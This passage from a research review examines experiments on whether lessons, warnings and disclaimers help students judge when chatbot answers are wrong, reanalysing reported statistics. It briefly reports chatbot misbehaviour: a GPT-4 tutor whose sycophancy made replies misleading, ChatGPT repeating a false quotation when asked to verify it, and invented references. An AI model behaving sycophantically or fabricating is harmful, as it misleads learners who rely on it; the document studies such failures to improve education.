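| | Control text (17 students) | Text on failures (19 students) |
|---|---|---|
| **Over-reliance (wrong answers adopted)** | 55.9% | 48.7% |
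| **Under-reliance (right answers rejected)** | 19.1% | 36.8% |
| **d'** | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| **c** | −0.51 | −0.15 |

The percentages are the published group means, and d' and c are calculated here from them. The difference in over-reliance could easily be due to chance (p = .236, which matches a one-sided test), but the difference in under-reliance is less likely to be (p = .025). Students who had read about ChatGPT's failures rejected 28 of 76 correct answers, and the others rejected 13 of 68.

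If the text had taught students to spot errors, d' should have gone up. It went down, though the fall is too small to mean much with so few students. The change in c is clearer: students became more inclined to reject answers in general.

Added suspicion is still the simplest explanation. Puppart and Aru thought it a poor fit because a general aversion to ChatGPT should have reduced over-reliance too, but over-reliance did fall, by 7 points. If the text had left d' at 0.73 and only moved c to −0.15, over-reliance would have fallen by about 14 points and under-reliance would have risen by about 11. In a sample this small, the observed fall of 7 points and rise of 18 are compatible with those figures.

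### How far to trust the result

The experiment was too imprecise to establish whether such texts reduce over-reliance. The 95% interval for the difference in over-reliance, calculated here from the group means and standard deviations, runs from about −27 to +13 points. A fall of 27 points would nearly halve over-reliance. Puppart and Aru suggest that a larger study would probably not find a large effect, but their data are compatible with one. The interval for under-reliance is also wide, from a rise of about 2 points to a rise of about 33.

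The rise in under-reliance may also be partly due to how the researchers excluded students. They dropped five who spent less than 30 seconds on the longer text, but applied no such rule to the control text. Students who skim instructions may also accept answers without much thought, so dropping them from only one group would make that group look less trusting. If those five had been kept and had accepted every right answer, the group's under-reliance would have been 29% instead of 37%.

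The students came from the minority of schools that agreed to take part, and had volunteered to solve maths puzzles for a chance to win a book token. They may have known more about ChatGPT than their classmates. Those who read the longer text felt better informed than the control group about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but not significantly better informed about its limitations, possibly because they already knew about them.

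Half the answers in this experiment were wrong, so some extra suspicion was reasonable, but students gained nothing from it because they were so poor at telling which answers to reject. The same suspicion would do much more harm than good with a chatbot that is right 95% of the time. At the rates in this experiment, a student given 100 of its answers would adopt about 0.4 fewer wrong ones after reading the text and reject about 17 more right ones. She would probably reject fewer right answers than that in practice, since she might notice that the chatbot was usually right.

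Puppart and Aru also removed ChatGPT's answer from the options once a student declined it, so that students would engage with the answer instead of automatically declining it and solving the puzzle themselves. A student who rejected a right answer therefore had only wrong ones to choose from. At home, she could doubt the answer, work through the problem, get the same result and accept it after all. Some of the rejections counted as under-reliance in the experiment might have ended that way.

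### Doubting without checking

Few of the students who rejected a wrong answer seem to have found the mistake. They rejected wrong answers 69 times and then chose the right option only 22 times, or 32%. Guessing among the four options would have given 25%. In the Florida programming experiment, by contrast, students who rejected a wrong recommendation gave the right output about nine times in ten.

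In a puzzle about weighing objects in pairs, 19 of the 36 students adopted ChatGPT's final answer even though one of its steps gave an object the obviously impossible weight of −200 grams.

Taking longer did not clearly help either. Students who spent longer deciding about the wrong answers adopted fewer of them (rank correlation −0.41), which Puppart and Aru link to slower, more analytical thinking. But students who spent longer on the right answers rejected more of those (0.35), so the slower students may have been more doubtful in general. The text did not slow students down; both groups averaged about 1.6 minutes on the first decision.

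In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review of research on how people handle chatbot errors, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) separate three things that studies often treat as one: whether people suspect an answer may be wrong, whether they check it and whether they rely on it. They also point out that checking can fail. The Estonian text may have affected only whether students suspected an error. Two of its three tips, asking again and asking for the reasoning, could not be followed with a screenshot, and the third, looking facts up, does little for a logic puzzle. The easiest lesson to apply was that ChatGPT is sometimes wrong, which does not help a student decide whether a particular answer is wrong.

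### An earlier text with a better result

An earlier experiment had a different result. In *A short-form AI literacy intervention can reduce over-reliance on AI* (2023), Morrill and Noetel gave participants a text that took about five minutes to read. According to Puppart and Aru, the text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. If both really fell, readers had become better at telling good advice from bad, since general suspicion alone would not reduce under-reliance.

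The results may differ for several reasons. Puppart and Aru note that earlier experiments used university students and simulated AI systems. A simulated system's mistakes may follow a pattern that readers can learn. Participants in 2023 had also had less time to discover the limits of AI for themselves. Or one of the two results may be a fluke, especially since the Estonian study had only 36 students. Puppart and Aru's summary of the earlier experiment gives no error rate or effect size, so it isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. The earlier result is a reason to repeat the experiment with more students and a current chatbot, but it is weak evidence that a handout would work.

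### Distrusting the source, believing the claim

A lesson can lower trust and still leave people believing particular false statements. Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025), in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, found this in two experiments with a total of 1,223 American adults. Most participants read a misleading article in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everyone. ChatGPT wrote the material and the researchers edited it. The named author was ChatGPT for some participants and a human for others.

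Before reading the ChatGPT version, one group read a passage on why AI-generated information can be wrong. In the second experiment, this passage was about 300 words long and explained that AI tools can invent statistics, quotes and experts. The article that followed contained such inventions, including a professor presenting research at a conference, all of them fictitious. Afterwards everyone rated their trust in AI-generated information and their agreement with statements about the economy. The researchers had told participants only that they were studying how people process information about economic affairs.

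In both experiments, the warning lowered general trust in AI but did not significantly lower agreement with the article's claims. The first experiment showed almost no sign of an effect on agreement (p = .603), but the second came close to significance (p = .071), so a small benefit is possible.

The second experiment also tested a correction. After the article, some participants read a few criticisms of the theory and were told that fact-checkers had found some of the article's arguments misleading. This reduced agreement, though not significantly more than the warning had (p = .41). The warning and the correction together worked best. Agreement among people who received both did not differ significantly from agreement among people who had never read the misleading claims.

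Spearing and colleagues suggest that warned participants knew too little economics to find the flaws. A novice using a chatbot is in the same position. She may know that chatbots invent dates but still be unable to tell whether a particular date is invented. She could learn this from a correction, but only someone who knows the answer can provide one, and a student working alone has nobody to do that.

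Another reason may be that people paid little attention to who wrote the article. They agreed with it about as much whether it was attributed to a human or to ChatGPT. If readers judge an argument mostly by how convincing it sounds, lowering their opinion of its author will not change their agreement much.

The experiments can't show whether the warning also reduced belief in true statements, because nobody read an accurate article attributed to AI. Agreement with statements about tax policy also depends partly on politics, so these results may not apply to a chemistry question with one right answer.

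### AI literacy and overconfidence

Some coverage suggests that teaching people about AI could backfire. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* quotes one of the researchers behind a well-known study as saying that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence", but the study supports a much weaker claim.

In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 American adults with an average age of about 40 answered 20 logical reasoning questions from the Law School Admission Test. They had to consult GPT-4o at least once on each question, and the paper describes no warning about errors. GPT-4o on its own averaged 13.7 right answers out of 20, so it was wrong about 32% of the time. Participants averaged 13.0 right answers but thought they had got 16.5. They were almost as confident in their wrong answers as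 in their right ones, with average ratings of 77 and 82 out of 100.

Participants also rated their own AI literacy. Those who claimed more technical understanding overestimated their scores more, but the correlation was only 0.21, or about 4% of the variation. Overestimation was not significantly related to their ratings of how critically they could appraise AI or how well they could apply it. In a second experiment, which promised people extra pay for accurate estimates, the correlation between overestimation and claimed technical understanding was 0.20 among the 245 who used ChatGPT. Fernandes and colleagues advise caution because the correlations are small.

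The second experiment also included 207 people who worked without AI. They overestimated their scores by 3.9 points, compared with 3.8 for the ChatGPT users. ChatGPT raised people's scores and their estimates by about the same amount, so it does not seem to have made them more overconfident in that experiment.

The larger problem is that participants rated their own AI literacy. People who overrate their knowledge of AI may also overrate their test results, however much they know. *GenAI-101* tested students' knowledge instead and found that those who knew more expected less of chatbots. So there is little reason to fear that lessons about AI make students overconfident.

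Both experiments give more reason to doubt that technical knowledge helps. Self-rated technical understanding was unrelated to how many questions people got right with ChatGPT's help. In Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, says that AI literacy can be very technical without helping people interact well with AI systems. That fits the Estonian results, where students who had read about next-word prediction felt better informed but judged ChatGPT's answers no better. Schools therefore can't evaluate a lesson by asking students whether they learned from it. Self-ratings were also a poor guide in the French workshop study, *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, where students' behaviour changed more clearly than their self-ratings did.

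### How media-literacy lessons can breed cynicism

Researchers who teach people to recognise misinformation have struggled for years to avoid making them suspicious of information in general. *The Landscape of Misinformation Literacy Games* (Abed, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2026) reviews 54 games designed to teach this skill. In one of the best known, *Bad News*, players spread disinformation themselves to learn how it works. The review notes that some media-literacy programmes lower trust in accurate news as well as in misinformation.

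Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, cite a reanalysis of such games which found that players became more sceptical but no better at telling true from false, much like the pattern in Estonia. They also cite evidence that people already doubt true news more than they believe false news. If so, a lesson that only adds doubt worsens the more common mistake, which is rejecting what is true.

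Their own experiment tried to avoid this. They analysed more than 200,000 fact-checked claims to identify the persuasion strategies misinformation uses, such as appeals to fear or authority. They then randomly assigned 749 American adults to one of five conditions. In the fullest version of the lesson, people read about the strategies, practised identifying them in three claims, received feedback, and were reminded that a claim can use persuasion and still be true. Everyone then rated how believable they found 20 claims about recent events, 13 of them false claims from GPT-4o and seven of them true.

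The lesson did not lower belief in true claims, which averaged 5.08 or 5.09 on a seven-point scale in all five groups. The gap between belief in true and false claims was only 0.23 points wider with the lesson than without it, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = .39). The gap widened by 0.42 points for claims about unfamiliar topics (95% interval 0.03 to 0.80) but hardly changed for familiar ones.

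The result for unfamiliar topics is the interesting one for novices. It was a planned comparison, though a secondary one, and the interval only just excludes zero. The reminder that persuasion is no proof of falsehood seems sensible, but the experiment does not show that people needed it, because those who learned the strategies without the reminder believed true claims just as much. (Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did seem to need it. When the researchers gave the model the same material without the reminder, it rated true claims as less believable than before.)

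Teachers can't use this lesson unchanged in a physics class. False news is often written to frighten or anger people, which helps readers spot it, but a chatbot explains a wrong formula in the same calm tone as the right one. To raise d', a lesson has to teach students a sign that is more common in wrong answers than in right ones, and the wording of chatbot answers to schoolwork rarely contains one.

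### Telling students where a chatbot fails

The kind of question may be a better sign of whether an answer is reliable than the answer's wording. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the approaches they reviewed, and that information about where a system tends to fail looks more promising. They cite Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), who found that descriptions of an AI system's typical failures helped people catch its errors and rely on it more appropriately in three tasks. Chiang and Yin tested a text of this kind in 2021. According to Puppart and Aru, it warned people that a system performs worse on data unlike its training data, and it reduced over-reliance.

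Explaining how chatbots fail could help a student decide which answers to doubt, even if she can't judge the answers herself. Suppose she asks a chatbot 80 typed physics questions, on which it is wrong 2% of the time, and 20 questions with diagrams, on which it is wrong 30% of the time. She can expect seven or eight wrong answers in all. If she has time to check 20 answers in her textbook and picks them at random, she will find one or two errors. If she knows to check the diagram questions, she will find about six.

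Some evidence suggests that a short lesson can make people selective in this way. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 592 Australian adults without a university education. Some participants saw a brief animation or a set of images about asking ChatGPT health questions. Both made people less willing to ask it about higher-risk health problems but did not change their willingness to ask about lower-risk ones. Their general trust in ChatGPT also fell. But the trial measured what people intended to ask, and none of them had to judge an answer. Avoiding risky questions is also a response to the harm an error could do, which is different from knowing where errors are likely.

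Nobody seems to have compared a lesson on specific chatbot failures with a general one for schoolwork. Blanchard and colleagues found no study that varied the kind of content to see whether people scrutinise error-prone topics more. The failures also change with each new model. A 2024 handout that warned students about simple logic puzzles would now make them doubt many correct answers from the best chatbots, and would not help them catch the mistakes those chatbots still make.

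## Lessons in which students practise questioning and checking answers

The Estonian students who read about ChatGPT's failures became warier, but those who rejected a wrong answer mostly had no better answer to give. A longer lesson can let students practise what to do when they doubt an answer, such as rewriting the question, asking another one or looking the claim up. Three recent studies tried such lessons with teenagers, but only one, from France, had a control group.

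### A two-hour workshop in a French school

In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues analysed the work of 116 students aged 13 to 15 at one middle school, 76 of whom had attended a two-hour workshop. The workshop first covered how language models produce text and why their answers can be wrong or incomplete. The class then discussed common problems in chatbot answers. Finally, small groups received a goal and a prompt, predicted whether the prompt would get a satisfactory answer, tried it, and revised it if necessary. The practice did not use any problems from the later test.

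Two days later, each student worked on six science problems with a chatbot, usually GPT-4o mini. Each problem came with a suggested prompt. Three prompts included the necessary details. The other three left out important ones, so the chatbot's answers to them were likely to be vague or incomplete. Nobody told the students that the prompts differed in this way. They decided whether to use each prompt, judged the chatbot's answer, asked more questions if they wanted to, and wrote a final answer in their own words.

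| | No workshop (40 students) | Workshop (76 students) |
|---|---|---|
| **Accepted incomplete prompts** | 66.7% | 51.5% |
| **Accepted complete prompts** | 79.2% | 74.4% |
| **Asked a follow-up question after accepting an incomplete prompt** | 27.9% | 59.2% |
| **d' (telling complete prompts from incomplete ones)** | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| **Final score out of 20** | 10.3 | 11.4 |

The clearest difference is that trained students asked more follow-up questions (p < .001), which few students did in the same team's earlier study. The comparison covers only incomplete prompts, so trained students may also have asked more questions after good answers. That would matter little, since an unnecessary question takes only a few seconds.

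The workshop's effect on students' ability to tell good prompts from bad ones is less clear. The difference in d' was not significant (p = .150), and a 95% interval calculated from the published test runs from about −0.1 to 0.6. Trained students also seem to have become somewhat warier of all the prompts. Calculated from the group rates, c, a measure of response bias, rises from about −0.6 to −0.3. That change alone would have lowered acceptance of incomplete prompts from 67% to about 56%. Clerc and colleagues found no change in response bias, but they measured it with β, whose logarithm is c multiplied by d'. β hardly changed because c moved towards zero while d' grew.

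The result most relevant to calibrated trust is that trained students' verdicts on an answer depended more on whether the prompt had been complete (p = .012). The difference is equivalent to a gain of about half a unit in d'. It comes only from problems on which students had accepted the suggested prompt. To protect students' privacy, the researchers did not collect the conversations, so they knew which prompts tended to produce poor answers but not whether a particular answer was poor.

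Most of those poor answers occurred because the chatbot lacked information, not because it hallucinated. A student can often notice missing information without knowing the science, for example when the problem is about a boat moving from a river into the sea and the answer only explains floating in general. A wrong formula is harder to notice because it can fit the question perfectly. The workshop did not cover checking facts against outside sources or recognising sycophancy, so its results provide little evidence about over-reliance on false answers. Vague answers are still a problem, though. In the Johns Hopkins quizzes, replies that missed the point were nearly as common as wrong ones.

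Trained students could also act on their doubts. Students without the workshop scored about 4.3 points lower on problems where they rejected a complete prompt than on those where they accepted one, while trained students scored 1.6 points higher. Being too suspicious did trained students little harm, apparently because they had learned to write an adequate prompt of their own, an option the Estonian students did not have.

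The workshop may have raised final scores by about a point. The researchers' test gives p = .040, but an interval calculated from the means and standard deviations runs from −0.2 to 2.4 points. Students' questionnaire answers did not predict their scores or any of the behaviour. The workshop did not reliably change any single attitude on the questionnaire, including trust.

### How much the workshop can take credit for

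The researchers assigned whole classes to the workshop according to the timetable. If a workshop class already had stronger science students or a teacher who encouraged questions, that advantage would look like an effect of the workshop. The statistical tests also treat classmates as independent of one another, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

Another problem is that the researchers dropped 27 students who attended the workshop but missed the test. The control group had only one session, so it could not lose students this way. If the absent students were less diligent than their classmates, dropping them made the workshop group look better. The researchers dropped another 19 students who had not finished all six problems. Trained students had also spent two hours discussing prompts and answers two days before the test, so they could probably guess what the researchers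 hoped to see.

These weaknesses could plausibly explain a one-point difference in scores, but are less likely to explain a doubling of follow-up questions. Students were tested only once, after two days, so nobody knows whether they kept the habit.

### Showing students real hallucinations

In *ChatGPT-5 in Secondary Education* (Sivenas, 2025), 109 sixteen-year-olds at three Greek high schools spent about eight hours on a course that included exercises with ChatGPT-5. Fewer than a third had used such a tool before. The researcher showed them questions he knew ChatGPT got wrong, including invented scientific facts and false historical details. The students asked ChatGPT the same questions, looked up the right answers and then searched for hallucinations on topics they chose.

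Afterwards, 36 students volunteered for short interviews. Many said they would now mainly ask ChatGPT about things they already knew something about, so that they could recognise a wrong answer. Sivenas calls this "epistemic safeguarding". Seven still expected to learn new things from ChatGPT without questioning its answers. Twenty-one were still unsure how accurate ChatGPT was. All 21 had read the notice under the chat box that it can make mistakes, but 20 of them thought this probably referred to calculations.

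Epistemic safeguarding, in which students ask a chatbot only about what they already know, would reduce over-reliance, but they would lose its help where they most need it. Looking up unfamiliar answers would also protect them, and they would still learn something. Nine of the students mentioned the need to verify answers, which they thought could take a lot of time.

It is also unclear whether the lesson produced this attitude or whether students acted on it, because the study had no control group and recorded what students said without testing what they did. Some of the London medical students interviewed by Alazzawi and Lam said they avoided ChatGPT for unfamiliar topics, although they had not had such a lesson. The researcher also chose questions he knew ChatGPT would get wrong, so the demonstration did not show how often it is wrong in general. Students might reasonably have concluded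 that it fails much more often than it does.

Li, Liu and colleagues did record behaviour in a Chicago study, *I would have completely trusted the LLM’s response*. They followed 19 high-school students through a 2.5-hour lesson in a summer course on AI in June 2025. Before and after the lesson, the students answered questions about current events, such as whether Beyoncé had brought her latest tour to Chicago, and found links to support one side of a debate. The researchers logged which tools the students used and whether they verified the results.

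In the lesson, students tried to work out when different models' training data ended, and learned why a model can produce a convincing reference to an article that doesn't exist. They also learned about models that search the web, sycophancy, and checking answers against other sources. Afterwards they were much more careful with questions about current events, but their behaviour hardly changed when they looked for links.

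Students who had just learned about invented references did not check references more often afterwards. Time may be part of the reason, since the task before the lesson asked for ten links in ten minutes. The rule to use a search engine for current events is also easier to apply, because a student can tell from the question alone that it is about something recent, before she reads any answer. To check references, she has to open each of the ten links and see whether it supports her argument.

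Before the lesson, every student said they knew chatbots could be inaccurate, but their behaviour didn't reflect this. The study had 19 students and no control group, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the lesson. Some may have come from doing a similar task twice. The improvement also concerns a weakness that matters less now that many chatbots search the web.

### Teaching people where a model fails

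Students who learned to distrust a chatbot on recent events had learned a pattern in its errors. Researchers have tried to find such patterns automatically and teach them, in four stages:

1. They run a model on a large set of questions and separate its right answers from its wrong ones.
2. A program looks for what the wrong ones have in common and describes it in words, for example "linear equations in one variable".
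3. People learn these descriptions as rules about when not to use the model, and practise applying them.
4. The researchers test whether the training helped.

When Mozannar and colleagues tried this in 2023 with GPT-3.5 and a broad multiple-choice exam, the training did not increase the number of questions people answered correctly with the model's help. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) tried to find the stage at which the approach had failed.

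They began with whether there were any patterns worth teaching. A useful pattern has to account for many of the model's errors without including too many of its right answers, so they measured two things:

coverage = wrong answers in the group / all the model's wrong answers

error ratio = wrong answers in the group / right answers in the group

Suppose a chatbot gets 100 questions wrong, and 30 of those are among 90 questions with diagrams. Diagram questions then have a coverage of 30%, which is their share of all the errors, and an error ratio of 0.5, because the chatbot got 30 of them wrong and 60 right. Stringham and colleagues treated an error ratio of 0.5, or one wrong answer in three, as the minimum for a pattern worth teaching. On 4,900 school maths problems, five topics met this minimum for GPT-3.5 and accounted for 37.6% of its errors. Only one topic met it for GPT-4o, accounting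 for 11.2% of that model's errors.

There are therefore patterns in chatbot errors, but they get harder to find as models improve. If a chatbot is wrong 3% of the time, there may be no school topic on which it fails one time in three. Teachers would then have to warn about topics on which it is usually right. It would still be useful to tell students to check those answers first, but bad advice to tell them not to use the chatbot for those topics.

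The second stage was a weak point. The researchers rated how well automatically written descriptions matched the patterns they already knew about, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match). The method that Mozannar and colleagues had used never averaged more than 3.25, and a description that scores 3 often leaves out something essential. Showing GPT-4o the wrong answers and asking what they had in common did better on most of the tests, averaging up to 4.5. A teacher who keeps a list of a chatbot's mistakes could look for common features by hand.

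The final stage matters because some tests can fail to show that a lesson worked. A student may learn that a model is bad at statistics and rightly decide not to trust its answer to a statistics question. If she can't do statistics either, she still gets the question wrong, and her score with the model's help is no better than before. Stringham and colleagues therefore asked people whether they would use the AI for each question, and counted how often they correctly predicted its failures. On this measure, 18 of 20 participants improved, and the average gain was large (Cohen's d = 0.88, p = .0009).

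These participants were very unlike school students. The researchers first recruited online workers, but many answered carelessly or misunderstood the task, even after the researchers rewrote the instructions. They then recruited from their own network, using doctoral students who research language processing, along with their friends. Participants without graduate training in computer science gained more, which is encouraging, but a task that confused online workers would probably confuse many 14-year-olds.

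Participants also answered the same 20 questions before and after the training, and there was no control group. Accuracy at anticipating failures rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts, but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning. Participants seem to have applied the descriptions to questions they did not fit. A student who learns that a chatbot is bad at "complex problems" could easily make the same mistake.

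For schoolwork, neither students' scores with the model's help nor their answers about whether they would use it are enough to show how well they calibrate their trust. A student who knows when to doubt the model may still score poorly because she can't solve the problem herself, unless the test allows her to look things up as she could at home. Another student may say correctly when the model will fail but copy its answers anyway.

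### Leaving the chatbot to check its answer

A student who doubts an answer but doesn't know enough to judge it can check what other sources say. Sam Wineburg, an emeritus professor at Stanford, calls this lateral reading. He and his colleagues noticed that professional fact-checkers spend little time examining an unfamiliar website before opening new tabs to find out who is behind it. In Peterkin's *Digital literacy in the AI era (Part 1)* (2025), a Stanford podcast, Wineburg gives the example of a nutrition institute whose site has scientific reports and a peer-reviewed journal. The site may impress a reader, but a search for the institute's name soon shows that food and drink companies fund it.

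School students can learn to question and check what they read on websites. In *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues, 2021), high-school teachers gave six one-hour lessons over three months, and the researchers compared their students with a matched control group. Wineburg has given different accounts of the results of what appears to be the same study, in Lincoln, Nebraska. On a podcast he said that students' ability to make thoughtful choices about what to believe grew by 40%, while in Education Week he wrote that they "nearly doubled their ability to make wise choices" compared with their peers. The lessons seem to have worked, but the size of the effect is unclear from these summaries. The Education Week article also mentions a Canadian study in which students used fact-checking techniques six times as often after seven hours of teaching, though that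 could still be infrequent if they hardly used them before.

In *What Makes Students (and the Rest of Us) Fall for AI Misinformation?*, Wineburg and Ziv (2024) recommend the same approach for chatbots. They object to telling students to watch for anything that "sounds fishy", since students are at school because they don't yet know much. They suggest comparing an answer with Wikipedia, where claims need sources that a reader can follow. Students then no longer have to judge the answer from its wording or their own knowledge.

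Looking up the source helps students less with chatbot answers than with websites. Knowing who runs a website helps a student judge every page on it, but knowing that OpenAI runs ChatGPT doesn't help her judge whether a particular claim in an answer is true, so she has to check each claim separately. This is feasible for a date or a quotation but much harder for a calculation or a chain of reasoning. She may not find a web page with her particular problem, and would then have to look up the method and compare the steps.

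If a chatbot names its sources, students can check them. In *AI Is Trained to Avoid These 3 Words*, Wineburg and Ziv (2025) describe a pilot in which students evaluated a ChatGPT answer that cited no sources. Some praised it for being thorough, and one wrote that it "gave a detailed response". The team is now trying out lessons on asking chatbots for sources, preferably expert ones. Students would still have to open those sources. When Wineburg asked ChatGPT to verify a supposed quotation about Japan's readiness to surrender in 1945, it repeated the quotation and attributed it to Japanese communications, which he knew was wrong.

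Teachers can use lessons that apply lateral reading to chatbots, including Digital Inquiry Group's *AI Chatbot Claims* and Mah's one-hour Stanford lesson, *How do I fact-check AI search results?* No published trial seems to have tested either one, or measured whether any lateral-reading lesson helps students catch more chatbot errors. The results with websites may not carry over to chatbots. Participants in *When the source is a bot* often questioned sources or compared results when they used Google, but tended to accept what a chatbot told them. They all asked the chatbot several questions, but to get more information rather than to test its answers. More follow-up questions, like those in France, therefore do not necessarily mean more checking.

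### Whether the effects last

None of the three studies with teenagers tested students again weeks later, so the nearest evidence on whether gains last comes from research on misinformation. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which gains from media-literacy lessons faded without reinforcement, and one in which an hour of in-person training in India produced no measurable improvement. Games and short messages that prepare people for misinformation have done better, with effects that lasted for weeks.

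Their own experiment tested whether people learn to check claims by being led through the process. About 2,200 adults in the United States, India and Singapore saw real photographs with false captions. Some received links to sources, some read an explanation, and some talked to a chatbot running on Llama 3.1. Before giving its verdict, the chatbot asked them to compare the picture with its caption, consider the evidence and check the source. A control group received no correction.

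Immediately afterwards, people who had talked to the chatbot were slightly better than the control group at telling true claims from false ones (d = 0.097, p = .023). The other two groups were not significantly better. A week later, without help, no group had kept an advantage. The chatbot group had declined relative to the control group, and Jaidka and colleagues suspect that people learned from the conversation to trust the verdict instead of repeating the steps. Across the three countries, this decline could be due to chance (p = .090), so it is safer to conclude only that the benefit disappeared.

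They also cite an experiment by Rani and colleagues in which 67 people discussed news with an AI system for a month. Participants' accuracy improved while they had its help, but four weeks later, without it, they did worse than at the start. MIT Media Lab, describing what is probably the same study, says that some people got worse the more they used chatbots.

In both experiments an AI system did much of the checking, whereas a lesson can make students do it themselves. The gains from such a lesson might last longer, but that needs testing. Such testing is practical, since *Personalized GenAI coaching and self-regulation in L2 writing* tested language learners without AI straight after a month of AI-assisted writing and again three weeks later. However, it measured self-regulation and dependence on AI, not whether learners could spot errors.

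### What practice adds to explanation

The French workshop included both an explanation and practice, and its control group had neither, so its results can't show which part helped. Comparing it with the text that Puppart and Aru tested doesn't help much. The workshop lasted two hours, about 28 times as long as students spent on the text, and was followed by a test on incomplete prompts instead of wrong answers. A lecture of the same length, without practice, might have worked as well as the workshop.

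Jaidka and colleagues came closer to a fair comparison by randomly assigning people to a written explanation or a guided conversation. The conversation had the larger immediate effect (0.097 against 0.042), but the difference is small, and they compared each group only with the control group.

Better evidence that practice can teach calibration comes from a much simpler task. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), people spent 50 trials judging whether an AI's answers were right, using its stated confidence as a guide. Their accuracy rose from 62% in the first ten trials to 86% in the last ten. They accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones, so they had not just become more suspicious. Even when the confidence signal was reversed, accuracy rose from 42% to 69%. People could hardly have learned to use the reversed signal without finding out whether the AI had been right.

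Practice can probably give students feedback on their own judgments, which a text cannot. This fits the experiments by Jones and colleagues, in which people learned how reliable a chatbot was only if they saw the correct answers. A student who marks 20 chatbot answers and then sees the key learns which of her doubts were justified. If she only discusses how chatbots fail, her judgment may stay just as poor while she becomes more confident in it. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested another kind of practice, in which American adults played the part of a model in training. They rated their own AI literacy higher than a control group rated its own (55.2 against 51.4), but among students in France such self-ratings did not predict behaviour.

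In *Learning to Trust*, though, the AI displayed a number related to its accuracy, which chatbots usually don't do. Students using a chatbot would have to learn from the type of question, a step that doesn't follow, or a disagreement with the textbook. Fifty answers containing two or three errors would not teach them much, so a teacher would need to include more errors than the chatbot normally makes, and then tell students how rare errors really are.

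To separate the effect of practice from that of explanation, researchers could randomly assign students to a lesson that only explains, an equally long lesson that adds practice with feedback, or an unrelated lesson. Several weeks later, the students would do ordinary homework with a current chatbot. Researchers would plant some wrong answers in its responses, and nobody would mention errors to the students.

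## Warnings, hedges and other changes to how answers are shown

Lessons take hours of class time, but a company can put a warning under every chatbot answer at almost no cost. Because the warning appears with right and wrong answers alike, it isn't evidence that a particular answer is wrong. It might still raise d' (how well students tell right answers from wrong ones) by making them read more closely or check more often. Or it might only make them accept fewer answers, which would change c (their general tendency to accept or reject answers) but not d'.

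To find out which, researchers need to show students both right and wrong answers. None of the three main experiments on warnings for students did this in a usable way. In one, the tutor mostly misled students; in another, it never made a mistake; and in the third, neither answer was clearly wrong.

### Warnings tested on students

In spring 2024, Bo, Kumar and colleagues tested a GPT-4 tutor in an upper-year database course in Canada (*Disclosures & Disclaimers*). The 199 students first answered a hard question about database locking by themselves, then revised their answers with the tutor's help. For one group, the researchers instructed the tutor to end each reply with a disclaimer, such as "Remember to double-check your analysis for accuracy."

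One of the options in this question was "None of these", and when students asked the tutor whether a particular option was correct, its sycophancy often made its replies unhelpful or misleading. The paper doesn't say what share of the replies were wrong. Students with the disclaimer lost an average of 0.05 marks out of 1 when they revised, compared with 0.14 for students without it (p = .06). The students with the disclaimer also changed slightly fewer of their choices, though that difference could easily be chance (p = .19).

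Bo and colleagues conclude that disclaimers may reduce over-reliance. But general suspicion of the tutor would explain the result as well as better judgment would, because a student who ignored the tutor completely would have lost no marks. GPT-4 was instructed to mention its limitations in a disclaimer at the end of each reply, and those instructions could also have made the rest of its advice more tentative.

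Students who saw the disclaimer wrote longer messages to the tutor, averaging 26 words compared with 22 for those who didn't (p = .03). Perhaps they were thinking harder about the question, but the researchers did not test whether longer messages led to better decisions. If the model were more accurate, the same disclaimer would appear mostly under correct advice.

The experiment also tested whether telling students what the tutor is for helps them. Some saw its full hidden instructions, and others saw a short summary of its goals and restrictions. Neither improved their scores. Students' confidence in their answers rose by 0.94 points on a seven-point scale during the revision, even though their answers got worse. Confidence rose less among students who had seen the full instructions, and they also pasted in the question less often.

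In a trial reported in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) gave 186 fourth-year medical students three cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After choosing one diagnosis, students saw an explanation, attributed to ChatGPT, supporting the other. Some students also saw a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that important information needs checking. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it.

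The result is too uncertain to say that the warning "failed". The 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.46 to 2.59, so the warning could have more than halved the odds that students changed their diagnosis or more than doubled them. There was also little reliance to reduce, since students kept their own diagnosis about 85% of the time. Kıyak and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's credibility was already too low for a warning to reduce it much. Students who adopt nearly everything a chatbot suggests, like those in the Florida programming experiment, might respond differently.

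The trial can't show whether the warning improved students' judgment, because the researchers wrote every case to fit both diagnoses, so changing one's mind was neither clearly right nor clearly wrong. Among students who kept their diagnosis, those who saw the warning were somewhat more likely to explain why they disagreed with ChatGPT (60% against 51%, p = .059), which might be a weak sign of closer reading.

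### A warning about a tutor that made no mistakes

A warning had a less obvious effect on younger students. In autumn 2025, Nagashima, Hladký and Rief studied 252 seventh-graders, aged 12 and 13, at a school in Tokyo for *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*. The students solved pairs of linear equations with help from Maddox, a cartoon fox. The researchers had written Maddox's error-free hints and feedback in advance rather than using a language model.

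At three points, a pop-up told some students that Maddox could make mistakes and that they should think critically about his guidance. The others saw a pop-up asking them to read his messages carefully.

| | Warned that Maddox can make mistakes | Asked only to read carefully |
|---|---|---|
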